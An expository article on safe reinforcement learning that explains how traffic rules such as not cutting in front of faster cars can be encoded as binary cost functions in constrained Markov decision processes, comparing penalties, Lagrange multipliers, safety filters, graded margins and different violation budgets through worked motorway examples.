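# Encoding safety constraints and social norms as binary cost functions in reinforcement learning

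## Reward, cost and constraint in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to outcomes, such as points in a game or distance covered. Many tasks also have rules that apply regardless of the reward, such as not cutting in front of a faster car. A binary cost function gives the agent these rules as a second signal, which is 1 when an action is forbidden in the current situation and 0 when it is permitted. This idea belongs to the subfield of safe reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the subfield's goal as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints, both in training and in deployment.

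### A car on a two-lane motorway

The running example is a car on a motorway with two lanes in its direction of travel. Traffic keeps right and overtakes on the left. The agent controls one car, the ego vehicle, and once a second it picks one of three actions: keep its lane, move left or move right. It bases each choice on the current state, which contains the ego vehicle's lane and speed, and the distance and speed of the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in each lane.

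The next state depends partly on things the agent does not control. After the agent moves left, the driver behind may or may not brake. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. It depends only on the present state and action, which is the "Markov" property that gives the framework its name. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that still matters, such as an indicator that another driver switched on two seconds ago.

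Each action also brings a reward r(s,a). Here the reward is the car's speed as a fraction of 120 km/h, so a second at 120 km/h earns 1 and a second at 90 km/h earns 0.75. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten seconds away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards. A steady reward of 1 per second gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a steady 0.75 gives 7.5.

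States, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor together form a Markov decision process. The agent's side of it is the policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. For the best possible policy, the Bellman equation ties each situation to the ones that can follow it:

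Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), where V(s′) = maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For a suboptimal policy, an average over the policy's actions replaces the maximum in the equation.

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right lane at 90 km/h behind a lorry. There is a gap in the left lane, but a faster car is coming up from behind with a long queue after it, so the gap exists for this one second only. If the agent keeps its lane, it earns 0.75 a second from now on, and Q(s, keep) = 7.5. If it moves left, it earns 0.75 in the first second. After that, with probability 0.8, the road ahead is clear and the car holds 120 km/h; with probability 0.2 it ends up behind another slow vehicle. (For simplicity, the car then keeps whichever speed it has.) That gives

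Q(s, left) = 0.75 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7.5) = 9.3

and the best policy moves left. The driver of the faster car has to brake hard, but nothing in the calculation registers it.

An agent on a real road does not know the transition probabilities, so it cannot solve the Bellman equation directly. Q-learning, which Vasilev, Slater and colleagues (2019), in *Python Deep Learning*, credit to Watkins's work of 1989, estimates the Q-function from experience instead. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with what it has just observed, the reward r and the next state s′, and shifts the estimate a little way towards the new figure:

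Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the old estimate towards the new figure. If the agent's estimate for moving left is 8, and it then moves left, earns 0.75 and arrives in a state whose best action has an estimate of 10, the new figure with a discount factor of 0.9 is 0.75 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.75. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises to 8 + 0.1 × (9.75 − 8) = 8.175. The agent has to try actions to learn about them, and a common method is to pick one at random some of the time, which would cause some crashes on a motorway.

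### Why the rule stands apart from the reward

The simplest way to account for the hard-braking driver is to subtract a penalty from the reward, as much of the work on driving does. The reward in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) is a negative weighted sum of penalties for collisions, deviations from the desired speed, and needless lane changes and accelerations. *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights* (2024) uses two binary penalty terms, one for speeding and one for collisions, with large weights to prevent violations.

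A weighted sum fixes an exchange rate between any two of its terms. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives each lane change a penalty of 4 points and each collision a penalty of 1000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. At the system's top speed of 6 m/s, a collision is penalised 36,500 points, as much as 9,125 lane changes. Probably nobody has a view on whether 9,125 is the right number. The large collision penalty also made values jump near collisions, which hampered learning, so the researchers split the value function into one part for collisions and another for efficiency and smoothness.

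Reward functions often set the wrong trade-off between safety and progress. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail, largely by writing to their authors. They compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed this comparison, and seven of those nine gave the trip with the crash a higher score.

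Their second test also caught the remaining two. It looks for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. If a successful trip scores 100, a crash −10 and a parked car 0, then p is 1/11, and driving beats parking as soon as more than one trip in eleven succeeds. Knox and colleagues converted each p into kilometres per collision and set it beside accident figures for American drivers. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the most cautious one preferred driving to parking for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as their estimate for that teenager.

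These are rough estimates, and one of the nine reward functions was written for a racing game. They also show only that designers chose bad weights, not that no good weights exist. But the way designers choose weights makes good ones seem unlikely. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. A collision weight chosen this way reflects what made training go well, and possibly nobody decided how many crashes to accept. With a much larger weight, the agent may learn not to move at all. To address this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or starting training with a small collision weight and increasing it to its true value.

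*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that designers usually set the collision penalty by hand, and that a drive full of near misses then scores the same as a careful one. In the motorway example, the faster car brakes in time, so a penalty on collisions alone would not change the figure of 9.3. The designer needs a signal for the forbidden manoeuvre itself.

A passenger may well trade speed against comfort, but the designer can state a rule against cutting in without knowing what a saved second is worth. The rule should also still hold if the reward changes. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 2 for cutting in. Moving left is worth 9.3 − 7.5 = 1.8 more than keeping the lane, so the car stays in its lane. If the operator later doubles the reward for speed, the advantage grows to 3.6 and the car cuts in, even though the rule hasn't changed.

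### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two matters apart. It adds to the ordinary process a cost function c(s,a) and a limit d, the budget, and asks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] subject to Jc(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ] ≤ d

The first expression is the expected return. The second is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. The cost can measure any quantity, such as fuel or wear; in the binary case it is 1 for a forbidden action, such as moving left into too small a gap, and 0 for a permitted one. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. *CRPO* (Xu, Lang and Lan, 2021) defines a value function and a Q-function for each cost in the same way as for reward, so an agent can learn how much cost lies ahead of an action much as it learns how much reward does. The definition of the constrained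 problem assumes that at least one policy stays within budget, which may not be true on a crowded road.

The framework comes from operations research and engineering. Its standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), covers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. An earlier article, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (November 1996), proves that if some policy satisfies all M constraints, there is an optimal randomised policy that needs at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises.

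The motorway example shows why the best policy under a cost limit may have to be random. Suppose the gap in front of the faster car is too small, so that moving left has cost 1, keeping the lane has cost 0, and no further costs arise later. A policy that moves left with probability p has an expected return of 7.5 + 1.8p and an expected cost of p. With a budget of 0.1, the best choice is p = 0.1, for a return of 7.68. Always moving left would exceed the budget, while never moving left would give up return that the budget allows. The best policy therefore breaks the traffic rule one time in ten, which is permitted because the budget limits only the average cost. With a budget of zero, p must be 0.

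For small problems with known transition probabilities, linear programming can find the optimum exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a method in which the unknowns are the discounted frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state. The problem becomes a linear program because return and cost are both linear in these frequencies. Motorway traffic has far too many states for this method, so the agent has to learn instead.

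### Penalties, multipliers and removed actions

A cost can affect learning in three ways. The designer can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. The training procedure can keep the cost as a constraint and adjust a multiplier, which acts as a penalty that rises while the agent's cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Or a filter can remove actions that would violate the constraint before the agent chooses.

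The multiplier is an idea from constrained optimisation, named after Lagrange. It turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by putting a price λ ≥ 0 on cost:

L(π,λ) = J(π) − λ ( Jc(π) − d )

For any fixed λ, the best policy is simply the best policy for an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r(s,a) − λc(s,a). This is the same form as a hand-set penalty. The difference is that the designer chooses d, and training looks for the λ that goes with it by repeating the update

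λ ← λ + β ( Jc(π) − d )

where β is a step size and λ never drops below zero. Kushwaha and colleagues read the multiplier as the price of violating the constraint: a high final value means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to bring the cost down.

On the motorway, L = 7.5 + 1.8p − λ(p − 0.1), so the agent's best response is to move left when λ is below 1.8 and to keep its lane when λ is above 1.8. Suppose training starts at λ = 0 with β = 0.7, and the agent finds its best response in each round. It moves left at first, so its cost of 1 exceeds the budget by 0.9 and λ rises by 0.63 a round, to 0.63, 1.26 and 1.89. The agent then keeps its lane, which puts its cost 0.1 below budget, and λ falls by 0.07 a round, to 1.82 and then 1.75. At 1.75 the agent moves left again and λ rises to 2.38. It then keeps its lane for nine rounds before the next violation. Over the long run the agent moves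 left once in ten rounds, which matches the budget exactly, but no single round uses the optimal policy of moving left with probability 0.1. That policy is a best response only at λ = 1.8, where the two actions tie.

Real training is noisier than this, and its policies change gradually, but the same problem appears. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, list oscillation, breaches of the limit and sensitivity to the multiplier's settings among the known practical faults of multiplier methods. Xu and colleagues point out that after the agent is back within its budget, the multiplier can take a long time to fall, and until then it continues to restrict the policy. Their algorithm has no multiplier. Each update lowers the cost if the estimated cost exceeds the budget by more than a small tolerance, and otherwise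 raises the reward.

Another way to enforce a constraint is to remove forbidden actions instead of penalising them. Kushwaha and colleagues note that constraints which must hold at every time step are hard to learn, and that practitioners often enforce them with a safety filter outside the learning algorithm. In the motorway example, such a filter deletes "move left" while the gap is too small, and "move right" whenever the car is already in the right lane, since that would put it on the hard shoulder. The agent chooses the best remaining action, so no amount of reward for speed can make it choose a deleted one. However, the filter has to identify forbidden actions before the car carries them out, whereas a penalty can be applied afterwards.

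A filter is also limited to forbidding actions. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge where people stand and sometimes fall into the water. This kind of filter, which Dargasz calls a shield, can prevent the robot from pushing anyone off the bridge. But the robot must also rescue anyone who is drowning, and forbidding actions does not teach it how to reach them. Dargasz therefore proposes training the robot on rescue as a separate task.

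## What a binary cost function says

In symbols, a binary cost function is

c: S × A → {0,1}, with 1 for forbidden and 0 for permitted

S is the set of all states and A is the set of all actions. The label covers a single time step, so an action can be permitted now and still lead a few seconds later to a state where every action is forbidden.

### Equivalent ways to write the rules

A binary cost function contains the same information as a set of forbidden state-action pairs, F = {(s,a) : c(s,a) = 1}, or a list of permitted actions for each state, A(s) = {a : c(s,a) = 0}. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right lane and a faster car is 25 m behind it in the left lane. Moving left would cut in front of the faster car, and moving right would put the ego vehicle on the hard shoulder. So c is 1 for both moves, F contains both pairs, and A(s) contains only "keep lane". A filter uses A(s), and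 a training procedure that counts violations uses the values of c.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, turn a set of unsafe pairs into a reward term that is −K for pairs in the set and 0 for all others. K must be large enough that no other rewards can make up for a violation. Lin and Brown consider people who want different things from an agent but share the same safety rules. Let L be the number of steps in a run and R the largest absolute reward, apart from the penalty, that any of these people gives a single step. They prove that if K exceeds 2LR, all of these people prefer any run without violations to any run with one, because the other rewards of two runs can't differ by more than 2LR. For a one-minute drive with one decision a second and rewards between −1 and 1, any K above 120 is enough. A ten-minute drive needs a K above 1,200 for the same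 guarantee, although the set of forbidden pairs is unchanged.

Papers differ on which value means "forbidden". *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a function g that is 1 for safe state-action pairs and 0 for unsafe ones, so c = 1 − g. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses a function f that is +1 for safe pairs and −1 for unsafe ones, so c = (1 − f)/2. The word "safe" can also cover more than the current step. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a study of drone flight, the label depends on which states the drone can reach afterwards.

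### From a sentence to a label

Any driver understands "do not cut in front of a faster car", but a program can't apply it. The designer first has to turn it into a predicate, a statement about the state and the action that is either true or false. For example: the action is "move left", the nearest car behind in the left lane is faster than the ego vehicle, and it is less than 40 m away. An indicator, written 1[…], then converts the predicate into a number, 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false:

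c₁(s,a) = 1[ a = left and v_behind > v_ego and gap < 40 m ]

Converting the predicate into a number is mechanical, but writing the predicate takes judgement. The 40 m figure is not in the sentence, so the designer has to choose it. The required gap is also the same whether the other car is 1 km/h faster or 60 km/h faster, though few drivers would treat the two alike. The designer can make the gap grow with the difference in speed, and the cost stays binary however complicated the predicate becomes.

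Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, doubt that designers can write such rules well. In their example, a car leaving its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal may be fine at low speed, but not at high speed on a clear road or in bad weather. They therefore consider it brittle to set a fixed cost and threshold for time spent outside the lane. A binary cost can handle this example if the state contains the speed, the obstacle and the weather, but a designer who forgets the weather will get wrong labels on wet roads. Low and colleagues instead learn the cost from labels that accept or reject whole drives.

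Most tasks have several rules. Let c₂ be 1 when the car moves right from the right lane, onto the hard shoulder. A logical OR combines the rules into one label, which is 1 if the action breaks at least one of them:

c = max(c₁, …, cₘ) = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) … (1 − cₘ)

With several rules, an action is permitted only if every rule permits it, so each new rule can shorten the list of permitted actions or even empty it. Suppose the car is in the left lane beside a lorry, with a faster car close behind. Staying in the lane breaks a rule against blocking faster traffic, moving right breaks a rule against squeezing in next to the lorry, and moving left would hit a barrier. All three actions get the label 1, which gives no reason to prefer any of them.

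A designer can also keep the labels separate, as a vector (c₁, …, cₘ) with a budget for each, as in the definition Dargasz uses. The designer could then allow no collisions but tolerate some lingering in the left lane, whereas a single label would count both the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from drone networks, where the rule against collisions applies at every moment, limits on delay may apply over a window of time, and the battery reserve may apply to the whole mission. A vector can accommodate all of these, but the agent has to estimate each cost separately.

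### States, pairs and transitions

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a binary cost that depends only on the state and is 1 whenever the current state breaks a constraint. This works for collisions because two overlapping cars have collided, whatever manoeuvre came before.

A binary cost that depends on the state alone or the action alone cannot identify cutting in. Driving in the right lane is legal, and so is steering left when the left lane is empty. After the manoeuvre, the ego vehicle is in the left lane with a faster car 15 m behind, but the same state can arise when it has been overtaking for a minute and an impatient driver has closed up. A cost on that state would also penalise the ego vehicle for being tailgated. To tell the two cases apart, the cost must depend on both the earlier state and the action.

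Other rules concern the outcome. Whether the ego vehicle makes another driver brake hard depends on what that driver does next, so the cost is a function c(s,a,s′) of the whole transition. The designer can average it over the possible next states:

c̄(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) c(s,a,s′)

If the driver behind brakes hard in three cases out of ten, c̄(s,left) is 0.3, so the cost is no longer binary. This makes no difference to a training procedure that limits the average, because the expected total is the same under c̄ as under the original cost. A filter, however, needs a cut-off, such as forbidding any action with c̄ above 0.05. The cut-off makes the cost of each state-action pair binary again, but it encodes a slightly different rule.

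### Rules about the past

A binary cost function c(s,a) can't express the rule "at most two lane changes in ten seconds" if the state s contains only the lane, the speeds and the surrounding vehicles. Two cars can be in the right lane at the same speed, in identical traffic, when one has changed lanes twice in the last five seconds and the other has kept its lane for a minute. The rule forbids the first car to move left and permits the second to do so. But both cars are in the same state, so c(s,left) would have to be 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

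A binary cost function can express "at most two lane changes per trip" if the state includes a counter n that starts at 0, rises by one with each lane change and stops at 2. The state becomes (s, n), and the cost is 1 for a lane change when n = 2 and 0 otherwise.

The ten-second rule needs slightly more, because old lane changes have to drop out of the count and a bare counter does not show when. Two clocks are enough. Let u be the number of seconds since the latest lane change and w the number of seconds since the one before it, with both clocks stopping at 10. The cost is then

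c((s,u,w),a) = 1[ a is a lane change and w < 10 ]

If the car keeps its lane, both clocks advance by one second. If it changes lanes, the previous latest change becomes the one before, so w takes the value u + 1 (at most 10) and u restarts at 1. For a car that changes lanes at seconds 0 and 4, the clocks run as follows:

| Second | u | w | Another lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | permitted (the car changes lanes) |
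| 4 | 4 | 10 | permitted (the car changes lanes) |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | forbidden |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | forbidden |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | permitted |

The new clock values depend only on the old ones and the action, so the extended state has the Markov property again. The clocks have 46 possible settings, which makes the state space 46 times larger. A full record of which of the last nine seconds contained a lane change would instead make it 2⁹ = 512 times larger.

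The same technique works for limits on the total cost. Yang and colleagues describe a method by Sootla and colleagues (2022) that adds the remaining budget to the state, which turns a limit on the total into a condition for each time step. In Low and colleagues' method, the designer doesn't have to choose what to remember, because a neural network updates a running summary of the drive so far and uses it to estimate how much each step contributed to a violation. This summary is probably much harder to check than two clocks.

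### Graded costs and signed margins

A graded cost measures how bad a violation is. A signed margin h also measures how far away a violation is. It is zero or negative while the rule holds and positive when it does not. For the 40 m gap required by the cutting-in rule, h = 40 − gap, in metres. The table compares h with a graded cost, here h/40 when h is positive and 0 otherwise, and with the binary cost 1[h > 0]. In every row the car moves left in front of a faster car.

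| Gap | Margin h | Graded cost | Binary cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | −60 | 0 | 0 |
| 41 m | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 39 m | 1 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 5 m | 35 | 0.875 | 1 |

The designer can compute the binary cost from the margin, but not the margin from the binary cost.

A margin can also replace a yes-or-no test for collisions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats the car and the obstacle as rectangles and compares them along the length and width of each. For each direction, it adds the two half-extents and subtracts the distance between the centres in that direction. The smallest result is the margin. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, are one directly behind the other with their centres 12 m apart. The result is 1.8 − 0 = 1.8 m across the road and 4.5 − 12 = −7.5 m along it. The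 margin is −7.5 m, so the cars have not collided, because rectangles that touch must overlap in every direction. If the centres are 4 m apart, the results are 1.8 m and 0.5 m, and the margin of 0.5 m means the cars have collided.

### What the designer gains

A binary cost makes it easy to check a drive. Two people with the same log and the same predicate will count the same number of violations. With the graded cost from the table, a total of 1.75 could come from two cut-ins at 5 m or from seventy at 39 m. The binary counts, 2 and 70, are easier to interpret, but they don't show that the cut-ins at 5 m were far more dangerous. When a violation lasts, the count also depends on the time step. Five seconds on the hard shoulder count as five violations at one decision a second and fifty at ten.

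The designer also avoids converting between units. Jiang and colleagues combine the distance to an obstacle with a limit on how far the car may skid, and first have to divide each margin by a scaling factor to bring the two to a similar size. They then merge the scaled margins with a smooth approximation of the maximum:

h = (1/κ) log( exp(κh₁) + exp(κh₂) )

When both margins are exactly 0, this gives (log 2)/κ, or about 0.07 for κ = 10. The merged margin then indicates a violation although neither rule is broken. A logical OR avoids this error and needs no scaling factors. However, once violations of different rules go into one total, a second on the hard shoulder counts as much as a cut-in, even if nobody chose that weighting.

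The most common reason published work gives for using binary labels is that people have to supply them. Bennett and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that should not roll off a staircase, run over electrical cords or vacuum up its owner's belongings. The owner decides what counts as unsafe, and Bennett and colleagues consider a yes-or-no answer more natural for the owner to give than a number. Wachi and colleagues write that feedback is often binary, particularly when it comes from people. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) adds that people are less consistent when they give numbers.

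This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Chirra and colleagues cite Wachi and colleagues for the claim that binary labels are easy to give, but Wachi and colleagues state this in their introduction without citing an experiment. Chirra and colleagues also cite *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) for the claim that numbers are inconsistent. That paper is about comparisons between two pieces of behaviour, which may be a reason to avoid numbers but is not direct evidence for safe/unsafe labels. In Chirra and colleagues' own experiments, a script produced the labels from the true cost function, and they name trials with real people as future work.

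The evaluator must label a stretch of behaviour unsafe if any state in it is unsafe, which is a logical OR over time. This rule was chosen because counts of unsafe states, or free judgements of the whole stretch, were expected to vary more between occasions. In the driving scenarios, where the cost depended on speed, position and distance to other vehicles, it did not work for stretches longer than one step. The untrained policy drove so badly that the evaluator would have had to label every longer stretch unsafe, and a cost function can't be learned from labels that are all the same.

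### What the designer loses

A binary cost ignores severity. If the agent has to cut in, it has no reason to do so at 39 m rather than at 5 m, and it will choose 5 m if that saves time. Jiang and colleagues give this as a reason for a graded cost, which lets the agent distinguish slight violations from severe ones. Their cost is

c = V/ε, cut off below 0 and above 1

where V is the worst margin that the car will reach over the next few seconds, given the best steering and the worst disturbances, and ε sets how quickly the cost rises to 1. In simulation and with a real vehicle on slippery roads, their method reached the goal more often than the methods they compared it with. This result is for the method as a whole, which also looks ahead, so it does not show how much the grading contributed.

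Grading a cost does not by itself make it register near misses. Jiang and colleagues' cost is zero for every state they class as safe, however close to the limit. It becomes positive before a crash because V depends on future states, and a binary cost 1[V > 0] would become positive at the same moment. To register a near miss, the designer needs the margin itself or a cost that starts to rise earlier, say at a gap of 60 m.

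The label also has no slope. It is 1 at both 20 m and 30 m, so it doesn't show the agent that 30 m is better. Many learning methods can still learn from the label, because they adjust the probabilities of actions and do not need the slope of the cost itself. In the earlier motorway example, the expected cost of moving left with probability p was p, so it falls smoothly as the agent becomes less likely to move left. But the agent can estimate an expected cost only if violations appear in its data.

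*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example of how a constraint can fail when the training data contain no violations. The agent chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and cost 0 and an unsafe action with reward 1 and cost 1, and the budget is zero. Its learned model has never seen a violation, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, and the agent picks the unsafe one. The true cost exceeds the budget, which raises the multiplier λ, but the agent compares 1 − λ × 0 with 0 − λ × 0, so the unsafe action scores higher at any λ. A graded cost that starts only at the violation could fail in the same way. If the cost started at a margin before the limit, even data without violations could show that the unsafe action brings the agent closer to the limit.

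Rare signals slow learning in practice too. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) considers a task in which the reward for meeting the constraint arrives only at the end, and only if the vehicle has reached its target. It warns that this can make learning slow or even unstable. One remedy is to spread the signal over time. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings in which a supervisor's only feedback is to signal "stop" at the first unsafe step. This signal counts as a cost of 1, which the method divides among the steps of the recording during training, for instance as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 over the last four. The total is unchanged, so in theory the same policies stay within the limit. In tests on highway driving and robotic manipulation, policies trained this way broke the rules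 substantially less often than policies trained on the sparse signal.

Binary labels also make an unknown threshold harder to find. Suppose the agent has seen forbidden cut-ins at 10, 15 and 20 m and permitted lane changes at 60, 70 and 80 m. From the labels alone, the threshold could be anywhere between 20 and 60 m. The corresponding margins of 30, 25, 20, −20, −30 and −40 lie on a straight line that crosses zero at exactly 40 m. Bennett and colleagues show the same effect in a diagram where numbers leave a far smaller region of uncertainty than labels, even though only the numbers contain noise. They still work with labels, because people can rarely provide numbers.

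Wachi and colleagues point out that without some regularity, nobody could infer the label of a new state-action pair. They therefore assume that each pair has a graded score f(s,a) and that the probability of the label "safe" rises with this score, for example as 1/(1 + exp(−f)). If f = 0.1 × (gap − 40), the probability is 0.5 at a gap of 40 m and 0.88 at 60 m. The agent thus learns a graded score from people's yes-or-no answers.

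Finally, the label jumps at the threshold. A true gap of 40.5 m is permitted, but if the sensor reads 1 m too low, the gap is labelled a violation. If the designer of the motorway rule raises the threshold to 42 m to allow for sensor error, the car will miss some gaps it could have used. A graded cost softens the jump, but someone then has to choose how steeply it rises. Penalties in the reward can also jump at a threshold. *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* (2025) applies a penalty of 10 only when the robot is less than 5 cm from an obstacle.

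Yang and colleagues hold that margin-based methods make better use of continuous quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle, and suit safety-critical control with constraints on them. That seems right where such a quantity exists, but many traffic rules have none. A car has either crossed a solid line or not, and a designer who wanted a margin for overtaking on the right would have to invent one.

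## How many violations are allowed

A label of 1 marks an action as forbidden, but a constrained Markov decision process still lets the agent take that action as long as the cost stays within the budget d. A budget of 0.05 permits different things depending on the quantity it limits. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven common forms of constraint. When the cost is 0 or 1, each form limits either how often violations happen or how likely they are.

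### Expected counts and probabilities

Write cₜ for the cost at step t. Its expected value is the probability of a violation at that step:

E[cₜ] = 1 × P(cₜ = 1) + 0 × P(cₜ = 0) = P(cₜ = 1)

With one-second steps, a limit of 0.001 on the expected cost of each step allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation each second. A ten-minute drive has 600 steps, so if violations in different seconds are independent, the chance of at least one during the drive is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%.

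Let N be the number of violations in a drive of T steps. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

E[N] = Σₜ E[cₜ] = Σₜ P(cₜ = 1)

Because each cost is 0 or 1, the undiscounted expected sum of costs is the expected number of violations. Dividing it by the number of steps, T, gives the expected fraction of steps in violation. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a limit on this kind of average a mean-valued constraint. On a ten-minute drive with one-second steps, a limit of 1% allows six violations on average.

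The designer may care more about whether a drive contains any violation at all. A limit on P(N ≥ 1) is called a joint chance constraint. The expected count bounds this probability from above. N is a whole number, so the indicator 1[N ≥ 1] is never larger than N, and taking expectations on both sides gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

Wachi and colleagues' survey derives the same bound from Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. Because joint chance constraints are hard to handle directly, most methods rely on approximations such as this one or on extra assumptions. A designer who wants at most 5% of drives to contain a violation can limit the expected number of violations per drive to 0.05.

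The bound can be very loose. A car that commits one violation in 1 drive out of 20 and a car that commits twenty violations in 1 drive out of 400 both have an expected count of 0.05 per drive, but the chance of any violation is 5% for the first and 0.25% for the second. A drive of T steps has at most T violations, so the probability of any violation lies between E[N]/T and E[N].

A limit on the count can therefore rule out policies the designer would have accepted. Suppose a car strays onto the hard shoulder for 20 seconds in one drive in 25. Only 4% of its drives contain a violation, but its expected count is 20/25 = 0.8, sixteen times the budget of 0.05.

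### Discounting and late violations

The constrained problem usually limits the discounted sum, in which a violation at step t counts as γᵗ. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts as 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A car that breaks the rule five minutes into every drive therefore stays within a budget of 0.05. The table compares it with the two cars above, assuming their violations begin at t = 0.

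| Behaviour | Expected count | Chance of any violation | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation in 1 drive of 20 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.050 |
| Twenty violations in 1 drive of 400 | 0.05 | 0.25% | 0.046 |
| One violation at step 300 of every drive | 1 | 100% | 0.049 |

On a drive without a fixed end, a car can keep the rules for the first 757 seconds, break one every second from then on, and still have a discounted cost of only 0.99⁷⁵⁷/(1 − 0.99), which is just under 0.05.

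The discounted budget can make sense if drives end at random. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that discounted and undiscounted sums are equivalent if the length of the run follows a geometric distribution. With a factor of 0.99, each step has a 1% chance of being the last, so drives last 100 steps on average and only 4.9% reach step 300. If real drives last ten minutes, though, the discounted cost mostly measures violations near the start.

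A designer can correct for this with a smaller budget. Every violation up to step 300 counts for at least 0.049, so the probability of any violation by then is at most the discounted cost divided by 0.049. A budget of 0.05 × 0.049, or about 0.0025, therefore keeps that probability at or below 5%. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* similarly tightens its constraints by a margin to preserve safety up to a chosen time. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable limit on discounted cost can imply the limit on probability, but that the two are not equivalent.

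### Limits that hold on every drive

A constraint on the average number of violations allows some drives to exceed the budget d if others stay far enough below it. An almost-sure constraint instead requires N ≤ d with probability 1, where N is the number of violations in a drive. Since N is a whole number, a budget of 2.7 means the same as 2, and a budget of 0.05 the same as 0.

An agent needs memory to make the best use of a positive budget of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one state and two actions. Going left earns a reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was, while going right ends the run. With a budget of three units, the best policy goes left three times and then right. A policy that sees only the state cannot do this, because it has to choose left with the same probability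 every time. If that probability is above zero, the agent may go left a fourth time. The only such policy that is certain to stay within budget always goes right, and it earns the least.

As in the previous section, the solution is to add the remaining budget to the state. The agent then breaks the constraint only if it commits a violation when no budget remains. In the extended problem, the designer can therefore assign a cost of 1 to that event alone and set the budget to zero.

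The survey by Wachi and colleagues does the same for discounted costs. In this case, the remaining budget also grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step, because later violations count for less. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 0.05 grows to 1.02 by step 300 if no violations occur, which is enough to allow one.

### A budget of zero

With a budget of zero, limits on the expected count, on the probability of any violation, and on the number of violations in every single drive allow exactly the same policies. If N = 0 with probability 1, then E[N] = 0. Conversely, P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N], so if E[N] = 0, the probability of any violation is also 0, which means N = 0 with probability 1.

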